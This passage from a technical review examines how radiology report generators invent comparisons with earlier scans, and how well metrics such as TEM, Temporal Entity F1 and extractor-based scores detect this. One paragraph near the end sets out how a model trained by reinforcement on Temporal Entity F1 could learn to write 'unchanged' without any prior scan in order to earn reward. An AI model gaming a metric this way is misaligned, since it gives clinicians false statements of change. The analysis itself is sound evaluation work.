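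Li and colleagues used CXR-PRO for half of their paired data. Banerjee and colleagues released their edited reports as *ReXPref-Prior* (2024), warning that some comparisons remain and that GPT-4 occasionally deleted other information. *Temporal Inversion for Learning Interval Change in Chest X-Rays* (2026) uses a language model to remove comparisons from reports for a test of whether programs can match films to reports.

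### Giving the model context during training

Another approach leaves the comparisons in the training reports and gives the model the earlier studies they refer to. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* tests this with a framework called C-SRRG. The researchers trained one version of Google's MedGemma-4B on single images and another with additional views, the reason for the examination, the imaging technique and up to two prior studies. They then tested both without the added context and counted a report as a temporal hallucination if it contained any of their 33 terms.

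| Section generated | Trained on single images | Trained with context |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 611 of 2,668 (22.9%) | 285 of 2,668 (10.7%) |
| Impression | 1,734 of 3,955 (43.8%) | 1,021 of 3,955 (25.8%) |

The rates therefore show the effect of context in training, not of giving the model a prior study when it writes a report. The second version probably learned that comparisons go with prior studies, and so made fewer comparisons when there was no prior study. The other kinds of context may also have contributed, since the researchers didn't measure hallucinations for each kind separately.

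The exact rates depend on the word list, which leaves out "again", "remains" and "larger" but would count "no previous images". Both versions were scored with the same list, so the drop is more reliable than either rate alone. Scores for clinical content changed little. When neither version received context, the main F1 on the test set went from 40.2 to 40.6 for findings and from 52.7 to 51.6 for impressions. The version trained with context scored higher, at 43.4 and 57.1, when it also received context in the test.

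### Steering the model while it writes

The steering method of Li and colleagues, called SDLS, needs no retraining. They matched original MIMIC-CXR reports with their CXR-PRO versions, which gave 84,631 pairs with differences in the text, and used 5,000 selected pairs to work out which way to shift the model's activations. A language model sorted the findings into classes such as "improved" and "unchanged". For each class the researchers found the main direction in which the activations differed. They made these directions perpendicular to one another and averaged them, hoping to keep what the classes share, the habit of comparing, and cancel the medical content. If h is a set of activations and v the resulting direction, the steered activations are

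h′ = ‖h‖ × unit( h / ‖h‖ + λv )

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and "unit" rescales a vector to length 1. A negative λ pushes the activations away from comparison without changing their overall size.

The fall from 0.24 to 0.19 for BiomedGPT is based on the FilBERT classifier. A count of sentences with cue phrases also fell, from 0.22 to 0.16 per report. The same direction worked on reports from other sources, lowering FilBERT's estimate from 0.223 to 0.153 on CheXpert Plus and from 0.198 to 0.124 on IU-Xray. However, the paper reports the best setting for each dataset, and the best strength and injection point varied, so a hospital that had to fix them in advance might see less benefit. On a smaller model, the method raised the estimate from 0.270 to 0.290, and on LLaVA-Med it had no effect.

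The improvement may be smaller than it appears. FilBERT and CXR-PRO derive from the same 103 hand-edited reports, so the detector may be especially sensitive to the differences that the steering removes. A second measure, the share of each report made up of cue phrases, fell only from 0.81% to 0.79%. But that measure may be faulty, because the paper gives a share of zero for a report that contains "compared to", "increased" and "stable", all of which are on its list of cue phrases.

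It is also unclear how much the steering harms the rest of the report. The macro-F1 for naming findings rose, but RadGraph F1 fell from 0.0035 to 0.0026, and both RadGraph values are too close to zero to show much about whether the steering preserved the content. The published examples are more informative. In one, the unsteered report described effusions of different sizes, a severely enlarged heart and pacemaker leads. The steered report mentioned only mild edema and effusions on both sides, which matches the radiologist's short impression but leaves out the heart and the leads. In another, steering changed the stated position of a catheter tip from the large vein above the heart to a smaller vein that feeds it, although the X-ray was the same. The method can therefore alter statements about the current scan as well as comparisons.

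### What the emergency-department rates include

Lim and colleagues compared five generators on chest X-rays from 478 emergency patients in Seoul. The models received one frontal film each, with no clinical information or earlier images. Three chest radiologists judged every report, and the researchers calculated hallucination rates from 1,425 judgements per source.

| Source of the report | Judged to contain a hallucination |
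|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 (Microsoft) | 17.4% |
| MedVersa (Harvard) | 12.3% |
| Lingshu (Alibaba) | 11.0% |
| MedGemma (Google) | 5.4% |
| AIRead (Soombit.ai) | 0.3% |
| Radiologists | 0.1% |

These rates cover any information that a single frontal film could not provide, including invented comparisons and references to a side view, the patient's history or measurements. The researchers' examples include comparisons by MAIRA-2 and Lingshu, and a claim by MedVersa that someone had spoken to a physician. They did not publish a separate figure for comparisons, so MAIRA-2's rate of invented comparisons, as these readers judged it, could be anything up to 17.4%.

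The radiologists' 0.1% is not a fair baseline for comparison statements. The researchers had excluded 19 patients whose original reports contained such statements, so the remaining reports had almost none by design. The radiologists' reports were also very short, with a median of 5 words against 19 for MAIRA-2 and 275 for MedGemma, which gave them fewer chances to make any kind of error. MAIRA-2 may have been at a particular disadvantage because, as *TRACE* (2026) notes, it uses prior images and reports as context, and here it had neither. AIRead's low rate shows that a generator can nearly eliminate such statements on single films, although at least one of the paper's authors is affiliated with the company that makes AIRead.

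### Suppressing comparisons or supplying the prior study

Li and colleagues object that deleting comparisons from the training data leaves the underlying problem in place and does lasting harm to the model. A model that has never seen "worsened" in a report can't be expected to use the word when a patient does have an earlier scan. The same objection could be raised against preference training, which teaches the model to avoid comparisons in general. The objection is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how much a model's ability to make comparisons declines. Neither Ramesh and colleagues nor Banerjee and colleagues tested their models with an earlier scan supplied.

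Some developers avoid the problem by supplying the prior study. *CPVB-RG* (2026) adds the earlier X-ray to the model's input. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) includes the earlier image and findings in its prompt only when the patient has them. According to the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), that commercial model automatically compares the current scan with any available prior imaging. One step of Maeng and colleagues' system adds comparisons rather than deleting them, editing the draft so that every listed finding has a word describing change, such as "stable" or "increased".

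Supplying the prior study is clearly the better policy for follow-up scans, because doctors often want to know what has changed. It doesn't help patients who have no earlier scan or whose scans are at another hospital. Even after training with context, MedGemma-4B used comparison terms in a quarter of its impressions when it had nothing to compare, so those cases still need suppression or a detector. A system can use both policies, because the software that assembles the model's input can check whether it includes a prior study. Steering suits this arrangement because an operator can switch it off when a prior study is supplied, whereas a model trained only on edited reports would need a second model for follow-up scans.

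When the model does receive a prior study, a detector can no longer treat every statement of change as an error. A statement such as "The effusion has increased" may be correct, and checking it requires the radiologist's report or the images.

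## Scores that match words of change

The easiest way to check a longitudinal model's statements of change is to compare its report with the radiologist's. The simplest method compares only the words of change, not the findings, so if both reports contain "increased", that counts as a match. Temporal entity matching (TEM), from 2023, works this way, as does its later variant, Temporal Entity F1.

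### How TEM works

Bannur and colleagues introduced TEM to measure how well their model BioViL-T described change. Stanza, a language-processing tool, tags the terms in both reports that name an observation or modify one. TEM keeps only the tagged terms that appear on a list of 44 words, which the researchers compiled and a radiologist reviewed. The list includes "increased", "smaller", "stable", "new", "resolved" and "worsening".

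Each report is now reduced to a set of change words, which may be empty. Let Gᵢ be the set for the i-th generated report and Rᵢ the set for its reference report, with |G| standing for the number of words in a set and G ∩ R for the words that two sets share. TEM adds up the counts over the whole test set before dividing:

precision = Σ |Gᵢ ∩ Rᵢ| / Σ |Gᵢ|

recall = Σ |Gᵢ ∩ Rᵢ| / Σ |Rᵢ|

TEM is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, usually multiplied by 100. For example, a test set might contain two examinations. In the first, the radiologist used "increased" and "unchanged" and the model used only "unchanged". In the second, the radiologist used "improved" and the model used "improved" and "new". Across both examinations, two words match, the model used three and the radiologists used three, so precision and recall are both 2/3 and TEM is 67.

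### Temporal Entity F1

Zhang and colleagues adapted the score for their model Libra. They compare words exactly as written, without stemming (reducing related forms to a common root), so "increase" and "increased" count as different words. They also add a tiny constant ε, set to 0.0000000001, above and below the line:

precision = (|G ∩ R| + ε) / (|G| + ε)

recall = (|G ∩ R| + ε) / (|R| + ε)

The constant ε matters when a set is empty. If neither report contains a change word, precision and recall would be 0/0 without the constant. With it, both are ε/ε, so the score is 1. If only the model's report contains a change word, recall is still 1 but precision is about ε, so the score is practically zero. The score is also practically zero if only the radiologist's report contains one.

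*RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes Temporal Entity F1 in an open-source toolkit that computes many radiology report scores through one interface. Its code for the score, *f1temporal.py*, uses the same 44 words as TEM. It runs Stanza, but it also searches the plain text for every listed word and merges the two results, so the Stanza step adds almost nothing. Repeated words count once, so a model can match three statements of "unchanged" by writing the word once. If a tester supplies several reference reports for one scan, the code merges their words. When one radiologist wrote "stable" and another wrote "unchanged", a model that writes only "stable" gets a recall of 0.5.

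The code also calculates F1 for each report and then averages the scores, whereas TEM pools the counts first. The two results can differ greatly. Suppose a test set has ten examinations, and the radiologist used one change word in four of them and none in the other six.

| What the model writes | Pooled, as in TEM | Averaged, as in RadEval |
|---|---|---|
| One change word in each of the four, one of them matching, and none in the six | 0.25 | 0.70 |
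| No change words at all | 0 | 0.60 |
| One change word in all ten, one of them matching | 0.14 | 0.10 |

A model that never mentions change scores 0 on TEM but 0.60 on the averaged score, because each of the six examinations without change words counts as a perfect match. Inventing comparisons in those six lowers the averaged score from 0.70 to 0.10, a much larger drop than in TEM. TEM and Temporal Entity F1 values are therefore not comparable, even for the same model on the same reports.

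### What matching words can't tell apart

In the example pair, the radiologist wrote that the right effusion had increased and the left atelectasis was unchanged, while the model wrote that the effusion was unchanged and the atelectasis had increased. Both reports have the word set {increased, unchanged}, so precision, recall and F1 are all 1, although both of the model's statements of change are false.

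The table shows this and some shorter cases, scored by RadEval's rules.

| Reference | Generated | Score | The generated text is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion increased, atelectasis unchanged | Effusion unchanged, atelectasis increased | 1 | False twice |
| New left lower lobe infiltrate | New right lower lobe infiltrate | 1 | False |
| No new consolidation | New consolidation | 1 | False |
| Small effusion | Small effusion, similar to before | 1 | An unsupported comparison if the model had no prior study |
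| The effusion has decreased | The effusion is smaller | 0 | Correct |
| The effusion has increased | There is an increase in the effusion | 0 | Correct |
| Mild cardiomegaly | The heart is mildly enlarged | 0 | Correct, with no comparison |
| The effusion has increased | The effusion has decreased | 0 | False |

The score of 0 in the last row is right, but a correct synonym also scores 0. Zhang and colleagues give an example that looks more favourable. Their reference report states that an effusion has worsened. A candidate with "progressively worsened" scores 1, and one that only notes the effusion again scores 0. The general scores ROUGE-L and RadGraph F1 separate the two less sharply. But the better candidate would also have scored 0 if it had used "increased" instead of "worsened".

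Bannur and colleagues had already grouped many of these synonyms for a different experiment, in which they classified the model's next word as improving, stable or worsening. They put both "smaller" and "decreased" under improving. TEM doesn't use these groups. Matching groups instead of words would fix many of the synonym errors, but the example pair would still score 1, because the score wouldn't link each word to its finding, as LCC was designed to do.

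A set of sentence pairs in the same paper shows how common the synonym problem could be. A radiologist labelled 361 pairs as either paraphrases or contradictions about the course of a disease. Two of the published paraphrases change "unchanged" to "stable" and "increase" to "progression", while two contradictions change "worsening" to "resolution" and "unchanged" to "worsening". All four pairs would score 0 under exact matching. The researchers made 244 of the 361 pairs, 99 paraphrases and 145 contradictions, by swapping one change word for another, so exact matching should give most of them the same score. BioViL-T's text encoder, which compares sentences by meaning, sorted the full set with 88% accuracy.

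Negation causes the opposite error. Both scores treat "No new consolidation" and "New consolidation" the same, because they count the word "new" and ignore the "no". Such negative phrases are common in reports, so a generated report can match "new" in the reference while describing a disease that the radiologist excluded.

### Words on the list and words missing from it

Several of the listed words often describe the current film rather than a change from an earlier one. "Elevated" typically refers to one half of the diaphragm sitting higher than normal, "enlarged" to the heart, and "unfolded" to an aorta (the body's main artery) that has lengthened and bowed outwards, usually with age. All three can be seen on a single X-ray. A single-image model that correctly calls the heart enlarged therefore earns a match for describing change. If it writes "enlarged" where the radiologist used the synonym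 "cardiomegaly", it loses credit just as a model that invents a comparison does.

The list also omits common words of comparison. It lacks "persist", "remains" and "residual", which were among the five words that depended most on the prior image in BioViL-T's word-prediction test. It also lacks "again", "similar", "better" and "progressing". RadEval's search matches only whole words, so it finds "change" but not "changes". It therefore misses comparisons such as "no interval changes", although it also avoids counting "postoperative changes", which is not a comparison.

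As a result, a report can invent a comparison without using any listed word. In one published case, the single-image model BioViL wrote that "in comparison with" an earlier study, doctors had placed a port (a device for giving drugs into a vein). The radiologist had described no relevant change. BioViL's report contains no listed words, so it would score 0 against the radiologist's report, which contains "change". The same invention would have scored 1 against a reference with no listed words.

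### How far the scores fall without a prior study

When researchers withhold the earlier examination, these scores fall much less than they should if they mainly measured whether a model compares two examinations correctly.

Bannur and colleagues removed inputs from BioViL-T one at a time and in combination.

| Input to BioViL-T | TEM | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Prior image and prior report | 17.54 | 29.64 |
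| Prior report only | 16.30 | 29.35 |
| Prior image only | 16.00 | 28.67 |
| Neither | 13.65 | 27.78 |

Without a prior study, the model invented every comparison it made, yet it kept 78% of its TEM score. Even a version of the retrieval system CXR-RePaiR scored 12.5 without one. TEM responds to the loss of the prior study, since it fell more than ROUGE-L, which counts shared word sequences and dropped by only 6%. But some of that response may come from wording. When the researchers kept both inputs but removed the marker that separates the prior report from the new one, TEM fell to 15.50, about as low as without the prior report. The result without the marker varied a lot between runs, however.

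The results for Libra are harder to reconcile with the idea that the score measures comparison between images. Libra has a component called the Temporal Alignment Connector, which extracts details from the current and prior images, combines them and passes the result to the language model. Zhang and colleagues retrained Libra with parts removed or replaced.

| Version of Libra | Temporal Entity F1 |
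|---|---|
| After the first stage of training | 26.63 |
| Same, without the module that combines the two images | 25.96 |
| Same, without the whole connector | 25.39 |
| Same, with a general language model instead of a medical one | 24.78 |
| After fine-tuning the language model on findings sections | 33.52 |
| Same, without the module that combines the two images | 33.10 |

Removing the whole connector lowered the score designed to measure change by 4.7%, about as much as it lowered ROUGE-L (5.0%) and RadGraph F1 (4.5%), which were not designed for that purpose. The 4.7% drop probably overstates the effect of losing the prior image, because the connector also extracts detail from the current one.

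The choice of language model affected Temporal Entity F1 more than the earlier image did. Replacing the medical language model with a general one lowered the score by 7%, while the BLEU and RadGraph scores stayed level or rose slightly. Fine-tuning had a larger effect still, raising Temporal Entity F1 by 26%. In that stage the researchers froze the image encoder and the connector and trained only the language model on radiologists' findings, so the gain came from learning how radiologists phrase them. After this training, the version that received only one image scored 33.10, compared with 26.63 for the two-image version before it.

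Another experiment gives more support to Temporal Entity F1. Zhang and colleagues tested the finished model with a copy of the current image in place of the prior one. The score fell from 35.34 to 32.72, a drop of 7%, while no other score fell by more than about 2%. Of the 2,461 test images, 344 already had no prior image, so the drop among the others was about three points. Temporal Entity F1 was clearly the most sensitive of the scores tested, but the model still kept 93% of its original score when it had no prior image to compare.

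Part of the remaining score comes from lucky guesses, part from words such as "enlarged", which need no earlier image, and part from pairs in which neither report has a listed word. The published totals don't show how much each contributes. A more direct test would be to swap the current and prior images. Zhang and colleagues did this for one patient, and the generated report changed from describing new disease to describing improvement. Swapping the images across the whole test set would show whether Temporal Entity F1 drops when the direction of change is reversed.

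### RadEval's benchmark values

Xu and colleagues used their toolkit to compare several report generators on three sets of chest X-rays. The table gives the Temporal Entity F1 of four of these models on the findings sections. CheXagent is a general model for chest X-rays, and the CheXpert-Plus model is a small generator trained on MIMIC-CXR. The second column gives the average number of studies per patient in each full dataset.

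| Test set | Studies per patient | CheXagent | CheXpert-Plus | Libra (7B) | MAIRA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 3.6 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 18.0 | 16.4 |
| CheXpert Plus | 2.9 | 40.0 | 34.4 | 26.0 | 29.1 |
| ReXGradient-160K | 1.5 | 57.1 | 45.8 | 40.5 | 60.8 |

Libra and MAIRA-2 were probably tested on MIMIC-CXR without the input from earlier studies that they were designed to use. Zhou and colleagues list Libra among the models that take a prior image and MAIRA-2 among those that take both a prior image and a prior report. Xu and colleagues ran all the models with default prompts, on one or all of the images in a study, and do not mention supplying an earlier study. If none was supplied, every comparison in the benchmark was invented, whichever model made it. The ranking then can't show which model compares scans best, even though it places Libra and MAIRA-2 below models not designed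 to use earlier studies. It reflects how often each model happened to use the radiologist's words of change, or wrote none when the radiologist wrote none.

Missing prior images don't explain all of Libra's low result. Zhang and colleagues measured a Temporal Entity F1 of 32.72 for Libra on MIMIC-CXR without prior images, while Xu and colleagues measured 18.0 for what appears to be the same model. ROUGE-L also fell, from 36.2 to 20.9, so the generated reports must have been quite different. The most likely cause is the prompt. Zhang and colleagues gave Libra the reason for the examination and other sections of the radiologist's report, including the "Comparison" line, and a default prompt may have left these out. The test sets also differed slightly. A published Temporal Entity F1 score means little unless the researchers also publish exactly what input the model received.

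Scores differ more between datasets than between most of the models. All four models score lowest on MIMIC-CXR and highest on ReXGradient-160K, even though Zhang and colleagues trained Libra only on MIMIC-CXR. The way the score handles empty sets may explain this. Where patients have fewer examinations, radiologists have fewer chances to compare, so more reference reports should contain no change words. On those reports, any model that also writes no change words gets a full mark. The number of studies per patient fits this explanation, but there are only three datasets, and the CheXpert Plus test had only 74 findings sections. Different writing habits at the hospitals could also contribute.

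### Is the score useful for detecting temporal hallucinations?

Xu and colleagues call Temporal Entity F1 "particularly useful for detecting temporal hallucinations". Two of them, Xi Zhang and Zaiqiao Meng, also developed Libra and its version of the score. The current release of the RadEval package has a more modest recommendation, which is to use Temporal Entity F1 for "temporal consistency" in chest X-ray reports.

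The description holds for one kind of hallucination, an invented comparison in a report whose reference contains no words of change. When the radiologist wrote "No previous images", BioViL wrote of "little change" and would score almost 0. BioViL-T correctly wrote "No previous images" and would score 1, but the 43-fragment word list would flag this correct statement.

If the reference does contain a change word, a guess such as "unchanged" can get a full score by chance. The score can also miss errors in the direction of change. It drops if the wrong word is absent from the reference, but not if the radiologist used that word about something else, as in the example pair. This problem should be worst in long reports, because they are more likely to contain several different change words. The score would probably work poorly on brain MRI reports, which have about four times as many change terms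 as the findings in MIMIC-CXR.

A low value also does not show that a model hallucinates, because a reversed direction, a missed change, a synonym and a mention of an enlarged heart can all produce the same 0. Xu and colleagues compared nine other scores in the toolkit with radiologists' counts of errors, but published no such comparison for this one. Their description is too strong for the available evidence.

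Temporal Entity F1 is still useful because it needs no large language model or paid service, and anyone who runs the same code on the same reports should get the same score. GREEN, a score in the same package that uses a 7-billion-parameter language model, takes about 2.2 seconds per report. When a developer changes one part of a system and keeps the prompt and test set fixed, a large fall in Temporal Entity F1 is a good reason to read some of the reports.

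RadEval's code also returns the change words it found in each report, and these may be more informative than the average score. After removing "elevated", "enlarged" and "unfolded" from the word list, a tester can count the cases in which the model used a listed word and the radiologist used none. Nearly all of these cases should be invented comparisons if the model sees only a single image, but some may be correct if the model is longitudinal, since a finding may have been stable without the radiologist writing so.

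Training a model on the score would be riskier. The current RadEval package offers its metrics as rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce whatever scores well. If radiologists reading a given film use "unchanged" as their only change word in half of all reports and use no change words in a third, a single-image model would earn an average reward of at least 0.50 for writing "unchanged" and 0.33 for leaving the comparison out. It would therefore learn to write "unchanged" even though it never received an earlier scan.

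## Extracting which finding changed and in which direction

Word matching can't detect the errors in the example pair. To find them, a program first has to extract each finding, its location and its change label from every sentence. If it extracts "right pleural effusion: increased" from the radiologist's report and "right pleural effusion: unchanged" from the generated one, a tester can see the contradiction. But the extractor's mistakes carry over into any score based on its records, and language models make more mistakes with "worse" than with "unchanged".

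### Two findings in one sentence

Patel and Liu use this example in the instructions for their labelling model: "The left frontal lesion has enlarged while the right parietal lesion has decreased." An extractor first marks the words that name a finding, a place or a change. It then groups the words that belong together, so that "enlarged" goes with the left frontal lesion and "decreased" with the right parietal one. Finally, it labels each group.

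| Finding | Location | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Left frontal lobe | Worsened |
| Lesion | Right parietal lobe | Improved |

The location is essential here because both findings have the same name. Without it, the records would be the same if the two lesions' changes were swapped.

Some extractors mark observations and link related terms but don't label the direction of change. RadGraph-XL, for example, marks "larger" as an observation and links it to "lesion", but doesn't label the lesion as worsened. Patel and Liu added direction labels in Rad-Δ, their score for statements of change. A second model gives each marked observation one of six labels: new, worsened, improved, stable, resolved or none. Their program then treats linked observations as one finding and gives it their most frequent label.

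### Rules, word lists and lost links

RadGraph2, a 2023 extension of RadGraph, has labels for findings that appear, worsen, improve or resolve.

The estimate that about 40% of MIMIC-CXR reports state a change comes from Chest ImaGenome, a 2021 dataset that labels changes as better, stable or worse in particular regions of the chest. Its makers produced the labels using rules and a vocabulary that began with 8,752 phrases. They published the labels but not the program, so other researchers can't run it on generated reports. Doctors also labelled 500 of the reports by hand, which gave later researchers a test set.

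The link between a change and its finding is easy to lose, even when the source labels contain it. In *RECAP*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained a report generator on Chest ImaGenome labels. They worried that labels for separate regions would not carry over to other datasets, so they kept only whether anything in a pair of images was better, stable or worse. A patient could therefore be labelled both better and worse, with no record of which finding had improved and which had worsened. Both reports in the example pair would get the same labels, "stable" and "worse".

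These coarse labels still seemed to help the generator, whose TEM score fell from 30.4 to 26.9 without the progression information. But TEM doesn't measure the link between a change and its finding either, so the result doesn't show whether RECAP got that link right.

### Five language models on 500 reports

Wang, Figueredo and colleagues (2026), in *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation*, tested whether general language models could replace the rules. They gave five models 1,975 sentences from the 500 hand-labelled reports. They used one prompt to ask whether a sentence compared the scan with an earlier one, and another to ask which item on a list of 50, mostly findings, the sentence was most related to. They used a third to ask whether that finding had improved, worsened or not changed, and allowed the answer "unmentioned".

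The table gives F1 in percent. The "direction" column pools the three labels to its right.

| Extractor | Detecting comparisons | Direction | No change | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest ImaGenome rules | 82.7 | 78.5 | 82.1 | 76.6 | 72.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | 93.2 | 83.7 | 87.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| MedResearcher-R1-32B | 90.5 | 79.5 | 84.6 | 74.9 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 91.8 | 83.2 | 87.0 | 87.1 | 72.2 |
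| Llama3.3-70B | 94.0 | 78.9 | 79.8 | 79.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89.5 | 83.8 | 87.7 | 83.7 | 76.2 |

Llama3.3-70B was best at detecting comparisons, at 94.0%, but barely better than the rules at identifying the direction of change. A different model had the best result for direction, 83.8%.

Most of the gain in detection came from recall. The rules had 98.5% precision but found only 71.2% of the comparisons, while Llama3.3-70B found 96.8%. The 40% estimate depends on the same rules, so it is probably too low.

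For large-scale labelling, Wang and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-32B, which took about 2 seconds per query, compared with 32 for MedGemma. However, its F1 for worsened findings was no better than that of the rules. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model they also tested, reached 90.0% for direction and 87.3% for worsened findings, which suggests that much of the weakness on worsening comes from the chosen model rather than the method. They still had good reasons to prefer open models, since a fixed version gives repeatable results and can run inside a hospital.

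### Where extraction goes wrong

Qwen2.5-32B detected the comparison in every sentence that referred explicitly to an earlier examination. Nearly all of its clear detection mistakes involved words that only imply a comparison, such as "old". It also missed "No larger pleural effusions", although the prompt included that exact sentence as an example of a comparison.

More than half of the model's disagreements with the hand labels were harder to call mistakes, because the doctors who made the labels could read the patient's previous report, whereas the model was given one sentence at a time. "Bibasilar linear atelectasis is also noted", for example, counts as a comparison only for someone who knows what was in the previous report. Wang and colleagues suspect that Gemini did better partly by guessing at such unstated context. Guessing would bring its labels closer to the doctors', but a tester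 wants a program that records only what is in the report.

The model tended to answer "no change" when the wording about direction was unclear. It did so for a sentence saying that a slight increase in vascular congestion "would be difficult to exclude", which the doctors had labelled as worsened, and for "minimal residual" gas under the skin, which they had labelled as improved. Other errors involved new findings, which should count as worsened under this three-label scheme. The model also answered "no change" for a sentence that described both improvement and worsening.

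The prompt design probably makes such sentences harder to process. The model has to choose one item from a list for each sentence, so it can leave out a second finding. The list also doesn't distinguish left from right, so "New left lower lobe infiltrate" and "New right lower lobe infiltrate" produce the same record.

### What the labels showed about seven generators

Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B to label 95,169 follow-up reports from MIMIC-CXR. The model found a comparison in the findings section of 79% of the training reports and 91% of the test reports. Both shares are well above those of Maeng and colleagues, who counted fewer kinds of statement. Qwen labelled 59% of the comparisons "no change", 11% "worsened" and 10% "improved". Most of the rest concerned tubes and other devices, which it did not label with a direction.

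The researchers then compared seven report generators on 1,755 of the test reports. They used the same program to label the radiologists' reports and the generated ones, and checked whether the directions of change agreed for each finding. The table again gives F1 in percent.

| Generator | Prior study supplied | All directions | No change | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2Gen | None | 45.3 | 54.5 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
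| MedVersa | None | 43.1 | 52.2 | 12.0 | 17.3 |
| L_R2Gen | Image and report | 49.6 | 59.3 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| MLRG | Image and report | 48.5 | 57.7 | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| HC-LLM | Image and report | 51.3 | 62.2 | 15.6 | 8.5 |
| MAIRA-2 | Image and report | 56.3 | 67.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Libra | Image | 57.1 | 66.5 | 22.4 | 24.3 |

R2Gen invented every comparison it made, yet its overall score was about four-fifths of Libra's. Nearly all of R2Gen's score came from matching "no change". The scores for improved and worsened findings are more informative, and even the best systems stay below 25% on these. Extractor errors can't explain most of these low scores, because the same extractor reached 87% and 72% on sentences written by radiologists. Some of the matches must also be luck, because MedVersa, which had no prior study, did better on worsened findings than two of the systems that had one.

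MAIRA-2 and Libra led when Wang and colleagues gave them the prior images they were built to use, but both ranked below CheXagent in the RadEval benchmark on the same dataset. This supports the suspicion that the models did not receive those images in the RadEval test, though the two studies also used different scores and compared different sets of models.

The ranking does not seem to depend much on which extractor is used. It stayed nearly the same when the researchers relabelled the radiologists' reports with Gemini 3 Flash, and it agreed well with human labels on a sample of 100. All of this evidence comes from chest X-rays, and the researchers did not test the extractor on CT or MRI reports.

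### Training a small extractor on a large model's labels

Patel and Liu wanted an extractor that covered brain MRI and didn't need a large language model for every report. They had GPT-6 Sol label the marked observations in about 20,000 reports, half from brain MRI and half from chest X-rays. They divided these reports into three parts and trained a model on each pair of parts to predict the labels in the remaining one. They then trained the final extractor on those predictions, which should smooth out some of the random errors in the original labels. With 149 million parameters in its labelling part, the extractor is far smaller than the models that Wang and colleagues tested.

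They checked the program against 1,237 radiologist-verified labels for chest X-ray reports, from the test set that Bannur and colleagues released. Since that set has only three label categories, they counted "new" as worsening and "resolved" as improving. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89 for the findings the program located.

The errors were again concentrated in worsening findings. Among the located findings, the extractor agreed with 97% of the "improving" labels, 95% of the "stable" ones and 88% of the "worsening" ones. It also failed to locate 49 of the 515 worsening findings, so it correctly identified about 80% of all 515. When it labeled a finding as worsening, it was right 99% of the time. Agreement also varied by disease, from 99% for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) to 78% for pneumonia.

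No comparable set of verified labels exists for brain MRI. As a substitute, Patel and Liu had another language model, Qwen3.6-27B, label the same brain reports using nearly the same written rules as GPT-6 Sol. Kappa between the two models ranged from 0.76 to 0.88 across the four labels they compared. This agreement shows that different models can apply the rules consistently, but not that a radiologist would accept the rules.

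### Rules for difficult language

The rules are unusually detailed. Their main principle is to label what the report states and never infer a change from medical knowledge. The table shows how they handle some difficult wording.

| Wording | Label |
|---|---|
| "No improvement" or "has not resolved" | Stable |
| "No new hemorrhage" | Stable |
| Two measurements and no word of change: larger now | Worsened |
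| Two measurements and no word of change: smaller now | Improved |
| "Persistent but decreased enhancement" | Improved |
| "Again seen, slightly larger" | Worsened |
| "Similar to slightly decreased" | Improved |
| "May represent progression" | Worsened |
| "Evolving" | None |
| New since the last MRI but unchanged since a more recent CT | Stable |

Several of these rules fix errors that word matching makes. A directional word such as "decreased" overrides "persistent", since a finding can persist and still shrink. "Enlarged ventricles" gets no change label unless the report compares them with an earlier scan. "Progressive" doesn't count when it is part of a disease name, as in progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy. The chest X-ray version also doesn't label differences that the radiologist attributes to positioning or technique.

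Other choices are more debatable, such as labelling "no improvement" as stable. The phrase rules out only improvement, so a radiologist could use it about a pneumonia that has not responded to treatment and may even be slightly worse. Labelling "no new hemorrhage" as stable has a similar problem, because there may be no old hemorrhage.

The measurement rule does not allow for measurement error. Patel and Liu give the example of a "stable" brain tumour that measures 1.2 cm and previously measured 1.1 cm. It is labelled stable because the report's wording overrides the measurements. If the radiologist had left out "stable", the tumour would be labelled worsened, although a one-millimetre difference could easily come from how someone placed the markers on the screen.

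A radiologist could also object to how the rules treat doubt. "May represent progression" gets the same label as "has progressed", so a generated report could state a suspicion as fact without being penalised. The rules also label "similar to slightly decreased" as a change, whereas the doctors who labelled Chest ImaGenome chose no change for an enlarged area near the root of the lung described as "grossly unchanged to slightly smaller". Both readings are reasonable, but extractors that follow different conventions will give the same report different scores.

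"Evolving" is difficult to label because it means that a finding has changed, without specifying whether it is better or worse. Leaving it unlabelled avoids a guess but drops a real comparison. I think this is right for a score about direction, though a separate label for "changed, direction unclear" would keep more of what the radiologist wrote.

### Inferring change from presence

*TIM* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a longitudinal model that generates a report for both the prior and the current chest X-ray. To test whether its reports are consistent over time, the researchers run CheXbert on the generated reports and the radiologists' reports for both dates. They then compare each condition's labels across the two dates to infer whether it was stable, worsening or improving, so they do not need to interpret wording that describes change.

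The paper doesn't specify which marks lead to which label, but presumably a condition is worsening if it goes from absent to present, improving if it goes from present to absent, and stable if its mark stays the same. This works for findings that appear or clear up completely. But CheXbert doesn't record size, so an effusion that grows from small to large is marked present both times and would count as stable.

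In the example pair, the effusion and the atelectasis are present in both the reference and the generated report. If they were also present in the prior reports, this method would label the two findings stable in each report and give the generated one a perfect score.

A change of vocabulary can also look like a change in the patient. In one case from Dong and colleagues, the earlier report describes a small "consolidation" at the base of the right lung and no edema. The later report describes the "opacification" there as substantially decreased and probably fluid. CheXbert's mark for lung opacity goes from not mentioned to present, and its mark for edema from absent to present. The natural reading of these marks is that the edema worsened, and perhaps the opacity too, even though the radiologist was describing an improvement.

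The researchers had a more direct tool available, since they used the language model Qwen3-plus to extract descriptions of progression for training. Their test of consistency gives these F1 values:

| Version of TIM | Stable | Improving | Worsening | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the part that models progression | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Final version | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

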